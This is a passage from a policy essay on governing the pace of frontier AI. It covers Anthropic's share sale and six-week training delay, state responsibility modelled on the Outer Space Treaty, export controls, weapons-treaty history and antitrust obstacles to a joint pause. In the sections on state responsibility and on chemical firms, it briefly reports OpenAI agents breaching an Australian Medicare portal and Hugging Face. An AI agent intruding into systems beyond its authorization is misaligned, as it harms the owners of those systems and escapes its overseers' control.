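Anthropic's stock market listing and the training run delay it announced eleven days later offer a rough test of these incentives. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, the largest initial offering on record. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that it had prepared for the sale by telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks a company's moral concerns can't be relied on to coincide with its self-interest. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

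Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, and courts give directors wide discretion over how to meet it. The status therefore protects directors who decide to hold back but does not require them to.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. He called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

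The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company could keep improving its methods. Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experimental policy of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If this policy applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks.

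A company with a threshold above 1 should not have delayed at all. It may have delayed because it lost little by doing so, as the estimate of two or three days suggests, or because it gained something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that competitors then copy them, which he calls a race to the top. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

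Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). This is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because Anthropic announced it on the same day as major results in cryptography. Moreover, a company that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand a two-year one.

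### Who answers for a company's acts

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

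Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have suspected one, and they would have found it hard to confirm a truthful American denial. They would also have wanted to know whether the United States was legally responsible for what OpenAI's software had done.

Under the general rules of international law, it probably was not. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. A state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state is responsible only for its own failures, such as not taking reasonable care to prevent harm to other countries. In 1941, a tribunal held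 Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged crops and trees in the United States. Canada had agreed to submit the case to arbitration. It is much less clear what reasonable care requires of a government whose companies test AI agents.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private organisations carry them out. It also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. A government therefore can't excuse a breach of the treaty by saying that a company did it.

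This rule came out of a dispute between the same rivals that Palme wanted to reconcile. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space. The United States objected, since AT&T, a private company, had just launched a communications satellite. The two sides agreed to let companies operate in space on condition that their governments took responsibility for them. Neither country had to change its economic system, despite their opposite views of private enterprise.

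A state that has a duty to supervise companies can still fail to do so. In 2017 the American communications regulator refused to authorise four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, because they might be too small to track. The company launched them anyway on an Indian rocket the following January, and the regulator fined it $900,000 afterwards.

A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to authorise and supervise tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, and to answer to Australia for the intrusion into its portal. The rule could also require prompt warnings. After the Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders, including accidents at private plants. The United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents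 in September 2026, but a government can report only what it knows. A company that waits three months to tell a victim may be just as slow to tell its own government.

The space model would be harder to apply to AI agents than to rockets. Rockets take off from a few dozen known places, but an agent might belong to an American company, run on servers in Ireland and work for a customer in Brazil, and it isn't obvious which country should supervise it. Very large training runs are more like launches, because there are few of them and each needs an enormous site. Compensation would also be worthless after the kind of catastrophe that common security is meant to prevent. A rival would therefore get most of its protection from the duty to authorise and supervise, which a state can fulfil only if it has the power to refuse permission.

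### What governments can order

American law does not require a company to get a licence before training a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for dealings between the government and frontier developers, as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. The order encourages companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release.

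Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users. As the Harvard Law Review puts it, the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally". According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

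This is strong evidence that Washington can command an AI company. But export controls limit who may use a model, and they did not forbid Anthropic from training a stronger one. The legal basis is also uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreigner's question counts as an "export" by the company.

Procurement gave the government less influence. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. Lawfare reports that he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, then apparently dropped the threat. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain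 risk. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). No American company had received this label before, and Congress had written the relevant laws with foreign adversaries in mind (Quartz, 2026).

The courts were divided. One judge temporarily blocked the designation as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious" (Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*), while an appeals court in Washington left a Pentagon declaration in force in April (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). In September the Pentagon said the label still applied (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026)). Two months later, Anthropic held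 its record share sale, so losing the government as a customer had evidently not seriously harmed it. The Pentagon was also using its power to remove a company's limits on military AI, which shows that a government able to command a company may not use that power to require restraint.

The most drastic option is nationalisation. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Congress has more power than a president acting alone, and its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the sole owner of fissile material and of almost all the plants that produced it. But the government had built that industry itself, so it had little to take. To nationalise Anthropic, it would have to compensate the shareholders, which would cost about a quarter of annual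 federal spending at the share price on the first day of trading. The government would not need to buy the company to stop a dangerous training run.

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have been the largest in the world at the time. Since 2023, companies have had to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before offering them in China. These rules mainly concern the content chatbots produce for the public, but the same officials could presumably refuse approval for other reasons.

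In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In that respect, it is narrower than the American letter to Anthropic. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

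Both governments have thus shown that they can control the spread of AI made by their own companies. Neither has yet used its powers on safety grounds to stop a company from building a more capable system. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, and the Chinese government cannot withdraw them once they are public.

### Influence over governments

A government with enough power may still not use it if companies shape what it knows and wants. Early drafts of the June executive order asked for 90 days of access before release, but the final version asked for only 30 (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). In August, officials and the leading AI companies met at the White House to settle how the voluntary reviews would work. The government kept the resulting framework private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition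 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticized this, and smaller AI companies were also unhappy about it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

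All this may reflect rivalry with China rather than lobbying. When Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft, he said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Newsday). A president who wants to stay ahead of a rival might reject strict rules even if no company had asked him to. In the terms of the game, that motive is a large gain from racing, not a separate problem with companies.

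Companies spend heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Dependence on company expertise may be harder to remedy than lobbying. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with their developers, such as those it signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). A developer may not always be so willing to help. In its dispute with OpenAI, California alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public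 information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

The armed forces also depend on companies. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, and the US military's targeting system reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude. Hegseth had allowed six months for a handover, presumably because the Pentagon could not replace the model immediately. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). Having eight suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but more of its work now relies on the industry as a whole.

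Some of the industry's influence pushes towards restraint. The 1,386 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Critics doubt the companies' sincerity. After Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Even if a company is insincere, its public request for regulation makes it easier for legislators to vote for regulation. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* concludes that self-governance by companies will not be enough, and that governments have to set minimum standards so that careful companies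 are not at a disadvantage.

### Weapons companies

A defender of common security can object that none of this is new. During the Cold War, American companies built bombers, missiles and submarines for profit, and arms control still worked.

The American companies that made nuclear missiles could do little without the government, their only customer. It paid for development, decided how many missiles to buy and supplied the warheads. The companies could not offer the missiles to the public or launch them. When President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, its manufacturer, Rockwell, could not keep production going by selling the aircraft to anyone else. Anthropic, by contrast, still had its other customers when the Pentagon dropped it in 2026. A frontier AI developer also deploys its own product, often within weeks of finishing it, and uses it to help build the next one. Fujimoto and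 Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies are driving AI, and that these companies may give too little weight to national interests.

The objection is stronger for political influence. Rockwell had spread work on the B-1 across most American states, which gave many members of Congress a reason to support it, and President Reagan revived the bomber in 1981. President Eisenhower had warned about the political power of arms manufacturers twenty years earlier. The superpowers reached arms control agreements despite this lobbying, so corporate influence need not prevent an agreement on AI. But arms manufacturers needed the government to act, because they were lobbying for its money, whereas an AI company that wants to be left alone gets its way if the government does nothing.

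### Can states take charge when they choose to?

The opposite view is that private control of AI is temporary, because it lasts only as long as governments allow it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance. They have seen no credible account of how the present light regulation could remain stable. The June letter to Anthropic supports their expectation. One department, acting without a new law, got the company to take two of the world's most capable models off the market.

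If this view is right, companies are not the main obstacle to common security, and the argument depends on whether states want to hold back. Governments also would not have to wait for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulating developers at home may be a good first step. Domestic rules would give inspectors and officials practice and show a rival that the government could carry out its later promises.

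A government that takes charge of AI development may also race to build it. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the American government runs a national project to develop advanced AI and gain control over it worldwide. They consider this scenario unacceptably dangerous. A state running such a project would bear more of the loss from a catastrophe than a company does, but it might value military superiority more.

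Common security also requires a government to do more than intervene in a crisis. Its rival has to believe in advance that it will restrain its companies for years, even after an election or a change of policy. A letter that one official can send without consulting anyone is poor evidence of lasting restraint, because the same official can withdraw it just as easily. This letter was withdrawn after 18 days, and it was secret until Bloomberg published it. A law requiring companies to get permission for very large training runs would take longer to pass but be harder to reverse, and officials in Beijing could read it and see whether American courts upheld it.

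## Bringing companies into the agreement

Governments can pass a law requiring permission for large training runs without the companies' consent. But to draft it, they have to know what such a run looks like, which records a developer keeps, and how much an inspector could see without learning trade secrets. Most of the people who know these things work for the companies. The negotiators of an international agreement would need the same help, which raises the question of how much standing companies should get in return.

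### Four degrees of inclusion

| What companies do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Advise the negotiators | Nobody, though the advice can change the rules |
| Carry out a treaty under national law | Every company in a member country, whether or not it agrees |
| Make public commitments of their own | Companies that choose to sign, often with no penalty except embarrassment |
| Hold a seat or vote in the governing body | Whoever the body has power over, which may not include the companies |

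Companies can have a formal say in an agreement without being tightly bound by it. National law binds them most firmly but gives them no formal say. Employers, by contrast, have had votes in the International Labour Organization since 1919. Each country sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and all four vote separately. But the conventions they adopt bind only the states that ratify them, so employers' delegates vote on rules that do not themselves bind employers.

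Companies can make stronger public commitments than they usually do. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that let the unions take the brands to arbitration. One brand later paid $2.3 million to settle a case. AI companies have not signed a comparable agreement.

### The case for company signatures

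Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) makes the best-known argument for giving companies a formal role. Bremmer is a political scientist. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, at the time, so he was proposing a role that he might have filled himself.

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. They say that only these companies understand most of what they are building, and that governments write rules too slowly to catch up. In this "technopolar" order, as they call it, technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states once held. They conclude that rules will fail if they leave the companies out, so companies should sign any agreement on AI. States would keep a final veto, settle some matters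 alone and guard against companies that try to bend the rules in their favour. Bremmer and Suleyman expect early involvement to make the relationship more cooperative and reduce the need for harsh regulation later.

They also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body in which central bankers and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. It would respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest developers, much as financial regulators deal with the largest banks.

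This argument shows that an agreement needs the companies' knowledge and obedience, but not that they must sign it. Companies can advise without signing, and national law can make them obey. Bremmer and Suleyman also insist that the rules must have no gaps, because one dangerous model could cause a disaster. Signatures are a poor way to close gaps, because a company can refuse to sign. Anthropic also did not act like a sovereign power in June 2026, when it withdrew two of its models after the US government restricted them.

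Governments have since taken up the milder parts of the proposal. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, as Bremmer and Suleyman had recommended, but nobody has created the stability board. Companies attend the international AI summits, though at Seoul in 2024 companies and governments signed separate documents. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes how states have responded to claims of a technopolar order with plans for "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over the technology they depend on. By 2025 Bremmer himself was writing about a "frightening fusion of tech power and state power", according to GZERO Media. If the two are fusing, having a company sign alongside its government adds less than it seemed to in 2023.

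### How the chemical industry came to support a ban

The American chemical industry at first opposed chemical disarmament. Part of it made poison gas in the First World War, and it successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. But in 1978 the industry's main trade association began to support a global ban. The association's 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's production capacity.

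The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives three reasons for this. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They preferred helping to write the treaty to being handed one they disliked. And public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had taught them that being associated with such weapons could damage their image.

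Companies from other countries joined later. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's authority for the treaty, says the global industry took an active part in the negotiations from 1986. In September 1989, negotiators met representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity at a conference in Canberra. Until then, major producers had disagreed about inspections. There they issued a joint statement in favour of a ban, and Australia's chief industry delegate said that the global industry had never before made a statement on anything (Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*).

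After Canberra, an industry forum met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Governments were also running trial inspections, some of them at commercial plants, to find out what inspectors needed to see and what companies needed to keep secret. The finished treaty has a separate annex on confidential information. The chairman of the American association's working group said that industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality".

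The resulting rules depend on how widely businesses use a chemical. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no commercial use, so a plant must report making as little as 100 grams. For chemicals with large civilian markets, the reporting threshold is 30 tonnes a year and inspections start at 200 tonnes. Inspectors give five days' notice of a visit to such a plant, stay no more than 24 hours and come at most twice a year. A company may cover sensitive equipment before they arrive. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, since a competitor had many other ways to spy.

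Industry asked for stricter rules as well as looser ones. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to extend random inspections to every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Under the existing draft, Western companies would have borne most of the burden, and a country could have cheated by using an ordinary plant that nobody inspected. The US government first favoured the proposal, then helped to narrow it because it would have covered some secret US military sites. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules.

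The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It binds governments, and each government has to pass a law that binds its companies. The chemical industry therefore had no vote on the text, although it had a great deal of influence over it.

### How the biological inspection talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and many hoped to copy the chemical treaty. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001.

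On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said inspections could expose companies' proprietary information while having almost no chance of finding anything useful in a country that was cheating. He also said the draft did not protect American biodefence programmes well enough, and objected to other countries' attempts to weaken export controls. A US review had found 37 problems with the text, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

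Drug and biotechnology companies had helped raise these doubts. A drug company may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on one product, and an inspector might learn a good deal from the organism and the way the company grows it. The American industry accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but it wanted tight control over what inspectors saw. In 1994 the US government made the companies warier by mishandling a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The more control companies had over access, the less an inspection could prove, which gave officials who doubted the protocol another reason to oppose it.

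Commercial secrecy may not have decided the outcome of the talks. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that they were heading for failure whatever the United States did. Russia, which many suspected of keeping an illegal programme, wanted definitions that would have put some of its activities beyond challenge. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted binding limits on export controls. Developing countries proposed giving technical assistance visits priority over random visits, which might have left no random visits in a busy year. Biological weapons are also hard to police, because a few kilograms of an agent can kill thousands of people and a single room may be enough to produce it.

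Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until that February, so he had a reason to spread the blame. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the final talks that did not support the protocol. But several governments had publicly rejected the chairman's compromise text in May, and a government could support having a protocol while holding out for a different text. The American officials also disagreed about whether to use the chemical treaty as a model. Looking back in 2010, Mahley named the habit of doing so as one of the American concerns (Dando and Whitby 2025).

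### Why chemical firms agreed, and whether AI companies would

Chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on chemical weapons, since nerve gas made up none of the $292 billion of products that American chemical manufacturers shipped in 1991. An AI developer has more to lose, because its main product is its next, more powerful model, and investors have paid in expectation of much more than its existing models.

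However, drug companies were reluctant even though they did not sell biological weapons either. They had more to lose from inspections than the chemical companies did. AI developers are in a worse position than either group, since they would lose sales under a limit and, as the problem of checking data centres shows, could lose secrets to the people verifying it. AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because a very large training run cannot take place in a single room.

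Reputation may influence AI companies more than it did chemical companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, Axios reported. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei all signed the appeal for government help with slowing down that AI employees published that month (Fortune (2026)). Chemical companies in the 1970s worried mainly about the public, but AI companies also have to keep a small number of researchers who could work for a competitor, and some of those researchers want restraint.

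The chemical treaty also made it costly to stay outside. Members could sell some chemicals only to other members, and for others, produced in high volume, they needed a certificate of peaceful use from any buyer in a non-member country. During the 1997 American ratification debate, the chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. Such pressure could be even stronger for AI, because very few companies can make advanced chips. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it can threaten Chinese companies only with the loss of what they can still buy.

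An agreement would cost AI companies much more revenue than the ban cost chemical companies. The reputational pressure on AI companies is at least as strong, and governments could also apply trade pressure. Chemical companies supported a ban before any trade penalty existed, mostly because it cost them so little. AI companies would probably need a trade penalty from the beginning to support an agreement.

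### How companies have kept their commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*), and to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge those risks. The Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but both joined a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024.

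Companies from both rival countries made these commitments to restraint, but each company decides for itself which risks are too great, and no organisation has the job of checking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them (Tech Monitor).

Outsiders who have tried to check AI companies' safety practices have been critical. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies in July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, and none got more than a D for its plans to keep very capable systems under control. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that year on an earlier set of promises to the White House. The companies averaged about half of the available points overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights from theft. Both assessments relied heavily on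 what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights well without disclosing it would score badly. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without a timely safety report. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

In 2026 the sharpest scrutiny came from a California prosecutor, who claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If California proves this, voluntary promises will have some legal force, because a company that breaks one may be liable for deceiving its customers. But the ruling would also give cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

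The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less ambitious. Its six members, all American, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they use it to share information about safety and security. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller developer (Just Security). The Forum can spread good practice among its members, but it has no rule requiring any of them to stop.

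### Why competition law stands in the way

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem in American law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

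Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Act, because Congress had already decided that competition was good. A lawyer for an AI company could answer that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, which is much less true of a badly designed bridge, but nobody knows whether a court would accept this.

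The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a failed test leads every developer to stop work on similar models. If each company decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. The risk is greatest if the companies promise one another to stop. If they all instead sign a contract with an independent auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, their position is more defensible but still doubtful. Binding promises, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also prove an illegal agreement.

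On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow down together and wrote that some of their conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

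Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint, which contains no leaked documents, alleges a deal that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats the request for a waiver as proof that they knew the risk (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They are seeking triple damages, so the case could be expensive even though nobody has shown that the companies slowed anything.

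It is unclear how much the law deters companies. The three companies were evidently willing to talk before they had any protection. But talking about a pause is much less risky than signing an agreement to pause, and companies often wait months for official advice on whether a plan is legal, according to Just Security.

### Proposed exemptions

The most detailed proposal is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

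The bill has several safeguards. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall. But the written notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn that a restriction existed. The bill also lists China developing or deploying AI in a way that threatens American security as one of the risks. It is designed for American companies to act together, partly against Chinese ones, which falls short of common security.

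Senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had passed no exemption when the subscribers sued. The Trump administration has called the companies' own request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Its antitrust chief had earlier sounded more open, telling Semafor that he would consider "creative solutions" as long as his department could still act against unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

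New guidance from the competition agencies could achieve part of this without Congress. The agencies opened an inquiry into business collaborations in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually argues for less regulation, asked them to define kinds of safety work that companies could do together without fear of prosecution. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and neither guidance nor an American exemption would protect a company from European competition authorities.

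As Felstead points out, a law ordering every developer to stop at a certain threshold would solve the problem more simply, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The same is true of a treaty that each country carries out through its own legislation. Competition law is therefore an obstacle mainly to agreements that companies make among themselves, which is a further reason for negotiators to prefer national law to public commitments.

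### Objections to letting companies in

Critics expect companies to write rules that suit themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden his competitors, especially those who publish their models' weights. Karpf objects to the industry regulating itself even if Amodei's fears are sincere. The history of the two weapons treaties only partly supports the critics. Drug companies helped weaken inspections. Chemical companies protected their secrets but also asked for wider inspections than governments would accept, because they wanted their foreign competitors to carry the same burden. A large AI developer might likewise support strict verification for everyone, but it would also gain from rules that only a large developer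 could afford to follow. Negotiators can guard against this by also consulting smaller companies and independent scientists, and by letting only governments vote.

Commitments also tend to weaken when competitors press ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, with its officials citing the pace of its competitors. Anthropic did later delay a training run by six weeks, so companies don't give up all restraint. But when a company's promise depends on what its competitors do, somebody has to hold those competitors to the same commitment, and only governments can do that for all of them.

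Another objection is that company seats would lack democratic legitimacy. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and a seat in a security organisation would give them public authority that voters cannot take away. Defenders reply that these executives already make decisions that affect international security, and that signing would at least commit them publicly to some obligations. This is a fair argument for obligations, but those do not require a vote. Company votes would also be awkward between the United States and China. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that China has integrated its technology companies into the state, so Washington would probably see Alibaba's vote as a second vote for Beijing. Beijing might well think the same about the vote of an American company whose models the Pentagon uses.

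Companies outside the group can keep developing AI at full speed, as SpaceXAI could if the Frontier Model Forum agreed to slow down. An outsider would gain more as members lost more customers and researchers by holding back. National law addresses this problem inside each member country because it also covers companies that never joined the agreement, and control over chips may restrain some companies elsewhere. Neither would stop a developer that already had enough chips and a government willing to protect it.

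## Building advanced AI in a joint international project

Rival states could build advanced AI together instead of limiting what companies build. In a joint project, several states would own or direct a single organisation that develops advanced AI, either in place of national and company efforts or alongside them. Advocates hope this would relieve both strains on common security. States that pool their work would no longer be racing each other, and because they would still develop the technology, they could divide its gains rather than give them up. Governments would also take charge of work that companies now control.

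A joint project would make cooperation more attractive in the same way as benefit-sharing, but the money would come from the project's earnings, so neither rival would have to pay the other. But a member could leave with what it has learned. As with shared chips, that knowledge could raise its gain from racing enough to cancel out the benefit of staying.

### Five designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest monopoly. Only their consortium would be allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The suggested limit, a trillion trillion calculations, was about a twentieth of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so companies could not have repeated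 their latest training runs. The consortium would start with models no stronger than existing ones and look for designs it could prove safe. If it found none, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept the plan.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and Western AI companies. The partners would start by jointly funding one training run, then fund larger ones if it went well. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting the other partners, who could leave if they disagreed.

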